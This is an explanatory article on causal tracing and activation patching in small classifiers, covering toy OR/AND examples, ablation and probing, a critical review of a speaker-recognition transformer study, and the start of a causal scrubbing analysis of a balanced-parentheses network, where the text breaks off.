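# Causal tracing of small trained classifiers

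## What causal tracing measures in a classifier

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce its output. An experimenter runs the network on one input and stores the numbers its parts compute, then copies some of those numbers into a run on a different input and measures how much the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers developed it mainly on language models, but it applies equally to classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might identify the digit in an image or determine whether a string of brackets is balanced.

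### Inside a small classifier

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights that training has fixed, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. A neuron is one entry in a layer's output, and the value it takes on a particular input is its activation. The last layer outputs one raw score per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

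P(c) = exp(z(c)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

With two classes, A and B, the probabilities depend only on the logit difference D = z(A) − z(B), and the formula simplifies to P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)). A logit difference of 0 gives A a probability of 50%, +2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%.

Many of the small classifiers that researchers have traced are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, image patches, readings in a time series) and keeps a vector of numbers for each. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token i, a head computes a weight for every token j by applying softmax to the scores q(i)·k(j)/√n, where the "query" q and the "key" k are vectors of n numbers that the head derives from the tokens. The head then outputs the weighted average of another set of vectors, the "values". Next, a multilayer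 perceptron (MLP), a small stack of ordinary neurons, processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the token's vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream.

The class scores often come from a single token. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), for example, describes a transformer that takes 128 numbers computed from an elliptic curve (a type of cubic equation) and predicts whether a property of the curve called its rank is 0 or 1. An extra token called CLS comes before the 128 numbers, and the model uses only that token's final vector to make its prediction.

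A component is anything in the classifier that an experimenter can change separately. It can be a whole layer, a head, a neuron, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons.

Small classifiers make good test objects partly because the experimenter knows the labelling rule, and often wrote it, so an explanation can be compared with a known answer. Nobody has a known answer for how a language model recalls where the Space Needle is. Small networks also make it practical to test combinations of components. Intervening on each neuron in turn is straightforward, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes, but trying every combination of n neurons takes 2^n experiments. Twelve attention heads have 4,096 subsets, which is manageable, while the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability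 researchers use heavily, have more than 10^43. Retraining a small network also takes little compute, so a researcher can train one fifty times from different random starting weights and see whether the same components turn up.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the first mechanistic interpretability study was the 1986 backpropagation paper by Rumelhart and colleagues. They inspected every weight and activation by eye in a network on the scale of these small classifiers.

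### Three runs

The procedure needs two inputs that the network classifies differently. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, worked with an image transformer that they had fine-tuned to count black shapes on a grid. One of their clean images holds two shapes, and the network answers 2. Delete one shape and it answers 1. To find the activations that carry this difference, an experimenter does the following:

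1. Clean run: run the network on the clean input and store the activations of every component of interest.
2. Corrupted run: run it on the altered input and record the output.
3. Patched run: run it on the altered input again, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored clean one. Everything downstream then recomputes from the mixture.

Let P(clean), P(corrupted) and P(patched) be the probability of the clean answer in each of these runs. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, define two quantities from them:

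total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(patched) − P(corrupted)

Dividing the second by the first gives the share recovered:

share recovered = [P(patched) − P(corrupted)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

A share of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a share of 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. The share can exceed 1 if a patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it moves the output further from the clean answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the ratio to probabilities, as here. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, apply it to logit differences, which many researchers prefer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds a fixed amount to one logit shifts the logit difference by that amount wherever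 it started, while its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. For example, raising the logit difference from −1 to +1 adds 46 percentage points to the probability, but raising it from +4 to +6 adds fewer than two.

The experimenter repeats the third run for each component and compares the shares. When Huang and Chang restored the activation at the deleted shape's position, the answer changed from 1 back to 2, but only in the early layers. Restoring the CLS token had the same effect only in the final layers.

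A high share marks a place through which the difference between the two inputs passes, which need not be where the network does its counting. A clean activation from deep in the network already contains the results of all the clean computation before it, so restoring it restores those results too. For example, restoring the logits themselves trivially gives complete recovery. Finding where the network does the counting usually requires a comparison across layers.

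### From drug trials to language models

The reasoning behind causal tracing is older than its use on networks. In 2001 Judea Pearl described a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is called the "mediator". Causal mediation analysis is the set of methods for separating these two effects.

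In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the parts of a model through which a change in the input affects the output. They gave a GPT-2 model the prompt "The nurse said that". The probability of "he" as the next word was about 0.14 times that of "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this change flows through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes under "man". An experimenter can rerun a network on the same sentence under any intervention, whereas no drug trial can observe the same person both with and without the drug. On a set of pronoun sentences, intervening on ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as large an effect as intervening on all of them.

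Meng and colleagues named the method causal tracing and changed how the corrupted run is produced. They added random noise to the vectors that represent the subject of a factual prompt (such as "The Space Needle is in downtown") instead of choosing a second sentence. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of such vectors. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLPs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention, so they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. A later re-analysis, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported and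 absent for many individual facts.

Researchers have since increasingly swapped in a real alternative, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. The choice between the two methods can change which components stand out. For a classifier, any input from another class in its dataset can serve as the alternative. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the papers that apply causal tracing to classifiers.

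"Causal tracing" sometimes means restoring clean activations in a run corrupted with noise, and sometimes restoring them in any corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda advise avoiding the term. Of the two senses, the wider one fits classifiers. Activation patching is the more general operation of replacing an activation in one run with one from another, whether from clean to corrupted or the reverse.

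### Two hidden units, worked by hand

Denoising restores clean activations in a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, placing corrupted activations in a clean run. The direction matters because the two are not symmetric, which a network with only two hidden units is enough to show.

Suppose the input x is either 0 or 1 and both units simply copy it, so that h1 = h2 = x. The logit difference is

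D = 4·min(1, h1 + h2) − 2

The clean input x = 1 sets both units to 1. Their sum is 2, which the minimum caps at 1, so D = +2. The corrupted input x = 0 gives D = −2. Denoising h1 means keeping x = 0 but setting h1 to 1. The sum is then 1, which is enough to return D to +2. In probabilities, the total effect is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 and the indirect effect of h1 is also 0.76, a share of 1. Noising h1 means keeping x = 1 but setting h1 to 0. The sum is again 1, so D stays at +2 and h1 has no effect by this test.

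A second network has the same units but a different final step:

D = 4·max(0, h1 + h2 − 1) − 2

It gives the same answers as the first on both inputs, so ordinary testing on x = 0 and x = 1 can't distinguish the two. Patching can, because both patching results are reversed.

| Run | h1 | h2 | D with min | D with max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, x = 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Corrupted, x = 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
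| Denoising: x = 0, h1 restored | 1 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Noising: x = 1, h1 corrupted | 0 | 1 | +2 | −2 |

The first network computes a logical OR of its units and the second a logical AND. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude from the same two gates that, in general, denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the clean answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither property implies the other, so denoising alone will miss both units of the AND, and noising alone will miss both units of the OR.

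Both verdicts also depend on the pair of inputs and on which one counts as clean. In a language task, the clean prompt is usually the one that elicits the behaviour of interest, but a two-class network has no privileged class. If we call x = 0 clean and x = 1 corrupted in the first network, restoring one unit no longer changes the answer, while corrupting one unit flips it, so the network now looks like an AND instead of an OR, even though its weights are the same.

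Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the gap between the two tests as a single number, the interaction:

interaction = D(clean) − D(denoised) − D(noised) + D(corrupted)

The interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −4 for the OR network and 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 = +4 for the AND network. They prove that the effect of noising a component always equals the effect of denoising it plus this interaction. The interaction is zero when the later layers only add their inputs. Here the min and the max are not additive, and real networks have many such nonlinearities.

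Large interactions occur in practice. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and one attention head that copies the name into the answer behaves much like a unit of the OR. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that restoring this head alone raises the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head, while corrupting it alone lowers the difference by only 0.294. Heads that detect the repeated name have almost no effect when restored alone but a clear effect when corrupted.

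### From single patches to circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually look for one by patching components one at a time, then check it by patching or ablating everything outside it and comparing the output with the full network's. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two outputs agree. A circuit that passes is sufficient for the behaviour on the tested inputs, but it may not be the smallest such circuit or the only one. Causal scrubbing is a stricter version of this check that makes every swap of activations a hypothesis permits. Path patching narrows the intervention to a single connection.

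Noising finds components that belong to the circuit, while denoising finds a cross-section of it, a set of components through which all the relevant information passes. This set can be much smaller than the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, so someone who stopped there would miss the head that supplies "Nobel".

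Scores for single components are also a poor guide to the effect of ablating a group. The published circuit for the John-and-Mary task has 26 heads. Ablating those 26 lowers the logit difference by about 4.75, according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, yet ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads favor the correct name while the circuit is intact, but favor the wrong name once it is ablated.

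Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why patching one component at a time cannot rule out such surprises. If each unit in the OR network is noised separately, the output is +2 every time, as it would be in a network that always outputs +2. The difference appears only when both units are set to 0 together. (The corrupted run does that in this toy network, but in a larger one it changes everything at once and isolates no pair.) For components linked by a straight-line relation, they prove that single patches miss 30.0% of the dimensions in the space of cubic formulas for two components, and 71.4% for five. They propose patching the two components jointly and measuring the effect of one both when the other is clean and when it is changed. When they tried this on two heads from the John-and-Mary circuit, the downstream head's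 effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The limitation may therefore often be harmless, though they call that result exploratory.

### Removing a component instead of swapping it

Ablation replaces an activation with a value meant to carry no information about the current input, to see how the output changes. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the activation from a randomly drawn input. Counterfactual ablation uses the activation from an input that matches the current one except in the feature under study, so it is the same as noising.

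Zero ablation is popular but hard to defend in general, because there is no reason to treat 0 as neutral for a neuron whose activation is normally 5. In the AND network, the result depends heavily on the ablation method. Suppose x is 0 or 1 equally often and we ablate h1 when x = 1. Zero ablation gives D = −2, a confident wrong answer. Mean ablation sets h1 to 0.5 and gives D = 0, an undecided output that no real input produces. Resample ablation gives D = −2 half the time and D = +2 the other half.

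Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that such numbers combine. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm from inserting a misleading value, which makes the network mistake the input for a different one or leaves its internal signals in conflict. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant that hurts performance least. On the John-and-Mary task, the damage they measured for the median component was 11.1% of that under zero ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation, so most of the apparent importance under those two methods came from spoofing.

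In the AND network, the best constant for h1 is 1. Setting h1 to 1 leaves the output right on both inputs, so the measured damage is zero. The network therefore doesn't need the information in h1, since h2 holds a copy. But zero damage does not mean that the network, as trained, doesn't use h1, because the noising run has already shown that it does.

Ablation and patching from a matched input find different sets of components. Mueller and colleagues note that patching from a matched input isolates one contrast and finds only the components sensitive to it, while ablation finds any component the task needs, along with some that have little to do with the behaviour in question.

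### Reading information out with a probe

Another tradition, probing, does not alter the network. A probe is a second, usually very simple, classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations. A linear probe has one layer of weights. If the probe predicts the property well on examples it was not trained on, the property is decodable from those activations.

A probe can recover a property that the network does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) observes that early work largely assumed the network did use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In the two-unit networks, a probe on h1 recovers x perfectly for both the min and the max. A probe would also recover x perfectly from a third unit that copied x but whose outgoing weights were all zero,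 and patching that unit in either direction would not change the output.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the same gap in trained models. The experimenters split activations into features and sorted them by whether the probe, the model, or both relied on them. Ablating the features used by both flipped the model's output much more often than ablating the same number of features used only by the probe or picked at random.

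In Huang and Chang's counting network, probe accuracy and patching effects are mismatched in both directions. In the middle layers, a probe on the tokens where shapes sit recovers the total count only weakly. Yet copying such a token from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changes the answer to 2, even though the same shape occupies that position in both images. In the final layers, the probe's accuracy on these tokens passes 90%, but patching them does not change the answer. At the very last layer it cannot, because the class scores are computed from the CLS token alone. In the layers just before, the lack of effect is an empirical result about this network. A probe on the CLS token reaches around 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changes the answer only near the end. Huang and Chang suspect that attention heads are still writing count information into the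 token after the patch, which would dilute the patch's effect. They call this explanation preliminary, and it rests on 20 image pairs and one trained network.

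## A transformer that recognises speakers from vowel sounds

Kalnāre and colleagues applied causal tracing to a small transformer that identifies which of nine men is speaking from a recording of two vowels. The public dataset JapaneseVowels contains 640 of these recordings, in which the men say "a" and then "e" (Kudo, Toyama and Shimbo, 2000, *Japanese vowels*). Each recording is a series of 7 to 29 short frames, with 12 numbers per frame that summarise the spectrum of the sound. The training set has 270 recordings, 30 per speaker, and the test set has 370, spread unevenly over the speakers.

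The network needs inputs of equal length, so every recording has to fill exactly 25 frames, or timesteps. Three convolutional layers first combine each frame with its neighbours, and three transformer layers follow, each with eight attention heads. The network then keeps the largest value of each vector entry across the 25 timesteps, and a final linear layer turns the result into nine class scores. It classified 361 of the 370 test recordings correctly (97.57%), which left nine errors to investigate.

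### From layer to head to timestep

For the clean run, Kalnāre and colleagues chose recording 33, which the network assigns to speaker 2 with 100.00% confidence. For the corrupted run, they chose recording 44. It's also by speaker 2, but the network attributes it to speaker 3 and gives speaker 2 a probability of 10.72%. They report each patch's indirect effect on speaker 2's probability as ΔP, which can't exceed 0.893 here because the probability starts at 0.107.

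Two recordings by one speaker differ in length, timing and pronunciation all at once, though the researchers argue that the main difference is in how the model handles them. A successful patch therefore shows only that some difference between the two recordings passes through the component. Huang and Chang's pairs of images differed by a single deleted shape, so a successful patch there could be tied to that shape.

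The researchers first patched whole layers, replacing the outputs of all eight heads in each. Patching layer 0, the first transformer layer, raised the probability by about 0.89, nearly the maximum. The effect was smaller for layer 1 and smaller still for layer 2. They conclude that the earliest attention block carries the most critical signal. But an early patch also has an advantage of position, because layers 1 and 2 both recompute from it, whereas a patch to the heads of layer 2 passes through only one more MLP before classification.

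The 24 heads were then tested one at a time. Head 6 of layer 0 had the largest effect, raising the probability from 0.107 to 0.787 (ΔP = 0.68). Heads in layers 1 and 2 typically added less than 0.20.

According to the paper's text, heads 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7 of layer 0 each raise the probability above 0.78, but in the heatmap only head 6 does. The text is also inconsistent with the sum of the eight effects in layer 0, which is about 3.4. Five heads above 0.78 would contribute at least 3.36. Heads 1, 2 and 3 each add at least 0.10, since all three pass that threshold in a later analysis, so the sum would have to be at least 3.66. In the bachelor thesis behind the paper, *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks*, Kalnare (2025) writes only that each of the five heads is enough to restore the correct class, which fits the heatmap.

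Finally, they patched head 6's output one timestep at a time. About half of the 25 timesteps had effects below 0.01, and patching timesteps 6 and 8 slightly lowered the probability. Patching timesteps 1, 16, 21 and 23 each raised it by more than 0.05. The head's attention weights were also concentrated on a few timesteps, mostly near the end. This only weakly corroborates the patching result, because attention weights measure which timesteps a head reads from, while patching changes what it writes at a timestep.

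### Effects that do not add up

Patching the eight heads of layer 0 one at a time gives effects that sum to 3.4, but patching them all together adds 0.89. For the 25 timesteps of head 6, the sum is smaller than the joint effect. Their individual effects sum to 0.43, while patching the whole head adds 0.68. Kalnāre and colleagues attribute the timestep gap to "nonlinear synergies" that arise from attention, residual connections and layer normalisation.

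Both gaps could arise without such synergy, because the heads' effects on a probability do not add up even when their effects on the underlying score do. Let D be the log-odds of the right speaker, ln[P/(1 − P)], the counterpart of the logit difference used with two classes. Recording 44 starts at D = −2.12. Suppose that each of the eight heads adds 2.25 to D whatever the others do. One head alone then lifts P from 0.107 to 0.53, a gain of 0.425, and eight such gains sum to 3.4. All eight together lift D to 15.9 and P to almost exactly 1, a gain of 0.89. Heads that do not interact would therefore produce the observed figures.

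The same reasoning applies to the timesteps. Head 6 raises D by 3.43 in total. If this were split evenly over 25 timesteps, each would raise D by 0.137, which adds only 0.014 to the probability near the bottom of the curve. The 25 effects would then sum to 0.35, even less than the 0.43 observed.

In a third, more informative experiment, Kalnāre and colleagues ranked the 600 combinations of head and timestep by the effect of restoring each one alone. They then restored the top ten one after another, keeping the earlier patches in place. The table compares the effect of each of the first five patches alone with the effect it adds to the patches above it. The log-odds are calculated from the published probabilities.

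| Patch | ΔP alone | ΔP when added | Rise in D alone | Rise in D when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 7, timestep 21 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Layer 1, head 7, timestep 21 | 0.087 | 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Layer 2, head 7, timestep 22 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Layer 0, head 6, timestep 16 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Layer 0, head 3, timestep 17 | 0.062 | 0.127 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

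Measured in log-odds, the last two patches each add slightly less in the sequence than alone. They seem to reinforce the others only when effects are measured in probabilities, where each adds far more in the sequence. The patches in layers 1 and 2 overlap with the earlier patches, adding only a third and a quarter, respectively, of what they add alone. This is probably because restoring layer 0 already sends part of the clean signal to the later layers.

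The first five patches bring the probability to 0.54. The sixth lowers it to 0.48, even though it helped when applied alone, and after all ten the probability is 0.745. The drop at the sixth patch is the study's best evidence of interaction, because it could not happen with two classes and additive scores. With nine classes, however, it could happen without interaction. A patch might lower speaker 3's score but raise speaker 8's, for example, which would help while speaker 3 was the main rival and hurt afterwards. The raw class scores would distinguish between these explanations, but the study measures effects only in probabilities.

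### Drawing the effects as a graph

Kalnāre and colleagues combine these results into causal graphs with three tiers of nodes: timesteps, heads and speakers. An arrow from a timestep to a head is weighted by the effect of patching that head at that timestep, and an arrow from a head to a speaker by the effect of patching the whole head. Their smallest graph contains the five patches in the table, which they call a minimal circuit because together the patches raise the probability above one half. To show that the circuit is minimal, they would have to show that each of the five patches is necessary. The second and third add so little that they are candidates for removal, and the researchers list the search for smaller sets as future work.

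A larger graph includes every head with an effect of at least 0.10 and, for those heads, every timestep with an effect of at least 0.01. In this graph, timesteps 21 to 24 have the most outgoing arrows, and eight of the ten heads with the most incoming arrows are in layer 0.

An arrow from timestep 21 to head 7 means that the experiment replaced the head's output at position 21. It doesn't necessarily mean that the head uses the sound at timestep 21, because attention may have brought in information from anywhere in the recording. Even before attention, the convolutions have mixed each frame with up to four neighbours on either side.

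There are also no arrows between heads, so the graph cannot show whether a head in layer 0 works through one in layer 1. Testing that requires patching both. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, define the weight of an arrow from component u to a later component v as

w(u → v) = E(u, v) − E(u)

averaged over examples, where E is the effect of restoring the components in brackets. They interpret a large positive weight as a sign that v transmits part of u's effect. However, two components that work independently would also produce one, equal to E(v), so E(v) is needed for comparison. The first two rows of the table happen to supply such a pair. The weight is 0.045, while E(v) is 0.087, and the shortfall suggests that the two patches restore partly the same information.

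Testing every pair in a language model takes a lot of compute. In GPT-2 small, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri therefore shortlisted pairs whose patch effects rose and fell together across examples, then checked them by paired patching. The shortlisted pairs averaged 0.373 on the researchers' score for how much one activation influences another, compared with 0.122 for random pairs. The speaker network has only 192 pairs of heads in different layers, so an experimenter could test them all.

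Timesteps 21 to 24 may be prominent because of how the recordings were padded. Kudo, Toyama and Shimbo report 9,961 frames in the dataset, which is 15.6 per recording, so an average recording ends well before timestep 21 and the rest is padding. Kalnāre and colleagues describe the padding as zeros, but their data came from aeon, a Python library whose guide, *Loading data with unequal length series or missing values*, describes filling the gap with the recording's own mean plus slight noise. If the file was padded this way, the late timesteps of a short recording would hold the average spectrum of the speaker's voice, which is a very good clue to who is speaking. The influence of these timesteps would then come from how the library prepared the file, and would not show when in the vowels the sounds that identify the speaker occur. Whether this applies to the main pair, recordings 33 and 44,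 depends on their lengths.

The same doubt affects their provisional work with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a short list of active features. They trained one on the output of layer 0's MLP. One feature responded most strongly at timestep 22, always in recordings with peaks in channels 2, 5 and 9 and a dip in channel 7. They interpret this as a temporal pattern that recurs "across multiple speakers". But all of those recordings belong to class 8, and each class in this dataset is one man. They did not patch any of the features, so this part of the study is correlational.

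### Other recordings, other heads

To test robustness, Kalnāre and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second pair of recordings, both by speaker 3. The network classifies recording 123 correctly with 99.99% confidence. It misclassifies recording 114 as speaker 8, with 18.49% confidence in speaker 3.

Layer 0 again had the largest effect, raising the probability by 0.67 to 0.855. The steady decline with depth did not recur, since layer 2 added 0.55 and layer 1 only 0.41. The heads of layer 0 changed more:

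| Head in layer 0 | Recordings 33 and 44 | Recordings 123 and 114 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | restores the right speaker | −0.08 |
| 1 | at least +0.10 | +0.11 |
| 2 | at least +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 3 | at least +0.10 | +0.19 |
| 4 | restores the right speaker | +0.09 |
| 5 | restores the right speaker | −0.09 |
| 6 | +0.68 | +0.15 |
| 7 | restores the right speaker | +0.12 |

Head 3 is now the strongest, and head 6 has fallen from 0.68 to 0.15. Heads 0 and 5, each sufficient to correct the first error, make the second one worse. No single head comes close to correcting it. The eight effects sum to 0.59, slightly less than the effect of the whole layer, where in the first pair they came to almost four times as much. (In log-odds they sum to about 2.7, against 3.3 for the layer, so the heads come fairly close to adding.)

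The text again differs from the heatmap. It names heads 1 and 7 as the next strongest after head 3, but head 6 is second in the heatmap. It also describes the effects in other layers as far smaller or negligible, although one head in layer 2 adds 0.13 and one in layer 1 adds 0.11, as much as several heads in layer 0.

A change of speaker might explain the different ranking, since the network could rely on different heads for different voices, but a third pair in the thesis makes this less convincing as a full explanation. Both of its recordings, 58 and 31, are by speaker 2, like the main pair, and the network attributes recording 31 to speaker 9. The strongest single patch is head 4 of layer 0 at timestep 24, with an effect of 0.225, followed by head 1 of layer 1 at the same timestep. Only one of the top five patches is also in the main pair's top five: head 3 of layer 0 at timestep 17. In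 the second pair, timestep 17 is also among the stronger timesteps for that head, though the patch adds only 0.02. This recurrence across the three pairs is the most consistent fine-grained result in the study, and neither the paper nor the thesis mentions it.

### How sparse is the circuit?

Kalnāre and colleagues take the concentration of effects in layer 0 as evidence of "a sparse internal circuit" in which a few heads perform most of the computation. The cumulative patches give this some support. Ten of the 600 combinations of head and timestep recover about 70% of the lost probability in the main pair, and ten recover more than 95% in the third. Without a comparison set of ten random patches, though, it's hard to judge how unusual that is.

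At a threshold of 0.10, the larger causal graph for the main pair keeps 15 of the 24 heads, and the equivalent graph for the third pair keeps 14. Both graphs include every head in layer 0. In the second pair, seven heads would qualify at the same threshold.

The main pair looks more like redundancy than sparseness. If any one of five heads can correct the error alone, the heads resemble the units of the OR network. The paper reports only denoising, which cannot show that the network ignores the other heads. Noising or ablating those heads would test whether it does.

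The choice of donor also needs testing. Patching all of layer 0 copies in much of the information from recording 33, so the network may be classifying recording 33 instead of correcting its classification of recording 44. A donor from another speaker would help distinguish the two. If patching from a recording of speaker 7 made the network answer "speaker 7" just as readily, the patch would be transferring the donor speaker's identity. The test set also has 33 other donors from speaker 2, which would show whether head 6 matters for this error or only for this pair of recordings. Testing every combination of the nine errors, 24 heads and at most 87 donors from the same speaker would take little compute, since it requires fewer than 20,000 runs of a very small network. Repeating the experiment on a second network trained from a different seed would be another basic check, because the role of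 each numbered head can change between training runs.

The largest omission inside the network is the MLP blocks, which they never patched. Results from forecasting suggest this could matter. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, measured how much each block improved a linear probe's accuracy on properties such as volatility. In a model whose tokens each cover 16 time points, the average gain from the MLP was 3.2 times that from attention, and a version trained without attention produced forecasts within a few percent of the full model's. In a model whose tokens each cover one variable's whole history, attention contributed more. Neither model recognises speakers, but the contrast shows that the balance between MLP and attention depends on the design, so a map of the attention heads alone could miss most of the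 computation.

Kalnāre and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They patched only attention heads, they do not know whether the circuits would generalise beyond this dataset, and the non-additive effects make it hard to isolate independent causes. They add that choosing pairs and interpreting results takes a lot of expert labour, and that a peak in a time series lacks the ready meaning of a word. In the thesis, Kalnāre is more open about the narrow evidence, noting that the main analysis uses a single pair. Kalnāre presents the work as a test of whether the methods transfer to time series, not as a definitive account of the model's logic, and it succeeds as such a test.

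They also suggest using patches to correct a classifier's errors while it is running. In these experiments the donor was always a recording of the right speaker, so the experimenter already knew the correct answer. A working version would need some way to choose the patch without that knowledge.

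## A transformer that checks balanced parentheses

Kalnāre and colleagues could not check their graphs against a right answer, because no rule was known for telling the nine voices apart. Balanced parentheses have a short, exact rule. A string is balanced if all its parentheses pair up, each open one with a closing one somewhere to its right. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained how one small transformer applies this rule. They tested the explanation with causal scrubbing, a method they had developed.

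The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and it takes strings of up to 40 parentheses. A start token precedes the string, and the class scores come from that token's final vector. Chan and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 strings. About 92% were random strings of even length, to which they added enough balanced strings to make roughly 26% balanced. The rest included odd-length strings and strings that other models had misclassified. They used only random strings for the analysis because the network performs poorly on the tricky ones, and good performance there would be harder to explain. On random strings, the network is right 99.99% of the time.

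The measure of performance was the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is one half and almost zero when it is close to 1, but it can be 10 or more when the network gives nearly all the probability to the wrong answer. The network's average loss on random strings is 0.0003.

### The hypothesised algorithm

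A person might check a string by keeping a running count, adding one for each closing parenthesis and subtracting one for each open parenthesis while reading from right to left. The count must never fall below zero and must end at zero. Chan and colleagues think the network does much the same with proportions. For each position i, let

p(i) = (open parentheses from i to the end) / (all parentheses from i to the end)

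The hypothesised algorithm then applies three tests:

- Equal count: p(1) = 1/2, so the whole string has as many open parentheses as closing ones.
- First parenthesis: the string starts with an open parenthesis.
- Horizon: p(i) is at most 1/2 at every position, so no ending of the string has more open parentheses than closing ones.

A string that passes all three is balanced. Here are the proportions for two strings of six:

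| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p for `(())()` | 3/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| p for `())(()` | 3/6 | 2/5 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both strings have equal numbers of open and close parentheses and start with an open parenthesis. The first also passes the horizon test, so it is balanced. The second fails that test at position 4, where the remaining `(()` has two open parentheses but only one close parenthesis.

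The first-parenthesis test is logically redundant. If a string of n parentheses has equal numbers of open and closing ones but starts with a closing one, then n/2 of the remaining n − 1 are open. That is more than half, so the string already fails the horizon test at position 2. The part of the network that compares the counts still seems to apply the first-parenthesis test.

The hypothesis assigns each step to a part of the network. (Head 2.1 is head 1 of layer 2, with both numbers starting from 0.)

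- Head 0.0 computes the proportions. At each position it attends about equally to that position and everything after it. It writes a vector in one direction for open parentheses and in almost exactly the opposite direction for closing ones, so the average of these vectors encodes p(i).
- The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn the proportions into yes-or-no results.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the combined result of the equal-count and first-parenthesis tests from position 1 to the start token.
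- Head 2.1 collects the horizon results from all positions and writes the verdict to the start token.

The analysis of head 0.0 covers only positions that hold an open parenthesis. This is enough for the horizon test because, when we read from the right, the proportion of open parentheses can first exceed one half only at an open parenthesis.

A preliminary check had already shown that the explanation was incomplete. Chan and colleagues estimated how far heads 2.0 and 2.1 each pushed the output towards "balanced" on random strings. Head 2.0 should not push the output towards "unbalanced" for strings that fail only the horizon test, yet it did so for about half of them. Head 2.1 also didn't push the output towards "unbalanced" for some strings that fail both its own test and the count test.

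### Causal scrubbing, step by step

An explanation like this one implies that many changes inside the network should be harmless. If head 2.1 really reports only whether a string passes the horizon test, its output on one passing string should do as well as its output on any other. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a hypothesis about a network as defining which activations an experimenter can resample without affecting behaviour. Scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as possible at once:

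1. Write the hypothesis as a graph. Each node is a feature of the input, such as "passes the horizon test", and corresponds to a component of the network. Components with no node are, under the hypothesis, unimportant.
2. Split the network into a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. The tree computes the same function as the network when all the copies are identical, but the experimenter can now give each path a different input.
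3. Pick a reference string at random. Then work backwards from the output. For each important component, draw a random string that agrees with the reference on that component's feature. If the hypothesis also covers the component's own inputs, draw strings for those in the same way, matching them to the string just drawn. Unimportant components get a string drawn with no constraint.
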